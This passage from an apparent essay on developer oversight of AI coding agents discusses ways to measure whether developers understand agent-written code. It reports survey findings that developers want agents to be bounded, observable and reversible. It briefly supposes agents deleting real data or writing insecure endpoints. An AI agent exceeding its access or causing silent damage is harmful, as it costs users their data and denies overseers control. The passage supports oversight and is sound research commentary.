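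Measures of activity have similar problems. Opening a diff doesn't mean that someone read it, and a developer who stops typing may be thinking or looking at their phone. In their later study of coding agents, Qiao and colleagues point out that time spent on code doesn't show whether someone can explain it. They asked developers to explain their solutions and checked the explanations against the code. They scored the accuracy of these explanations separately from how well developers described their work process, since someone can describe clearly what they did and still be wrong about the result.

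Teams could use Kasibatla and colleagues' method and check what share of the rules a developer describes from memory are wrong. They should also count the important rules the developer left out, because otherwise a developer could score perfectly by describing one rule they were sure of.

This takes too long to do for every change, but a team could check a few each month. It would also give researchers a better way to compare tools than merge rates. If managers used the scores to rank people, developers would have reason to pick easy changes or memorize the answers.

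### Bounded, observable and reversible agents

Developers' own requests are more about control than comprehension. Wu and colleagues asked what would make people willing to give agents more autonomy and analyzed 175 answers. Two-thirds wanted agents to be more reliable. In 59% of the answers, people asked for agents to be at least one of the following:

- **Bounded** (34%): the agent works within limits on what it can access or do.
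- **Observable** (35%): the developer can see what the agent does and why.
- **Reversible** (19%): the developer can limit or undo the damage from mistakes.

One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it couldn't easily cause "a large, silent failure". Wu and colleagues propose that agents confirm the goal before starting, follow stricter rules for riskier actions, preview what an action will change, and provide ways to undo it. They haven't tested whether these features improve people's decisions.

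These requests are sensible, and software can enforce some of them even when nobody is paying attention. An agent without access to the live database can't delete real invoices while it works, and if the finished feature deletes invoices, a backup may make it possible to restore them. Most of the work is in setting up and maintaining the limits, logs and backups. Some failures still can't be undone, such as a stranger downloading private data.

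None of the three properties requires a developer to understand the code. An agent can stay within its limits and still write an endpoint with no ownership check. A complete log can show every step the agent took, but only 20% of the surveyed developers said they log or audit agent actions, and those who keep a log may not read it. A developer can restore deleted invoices from a backup without finding out why they disappeared, then lose more the next time a customer deletes an account.
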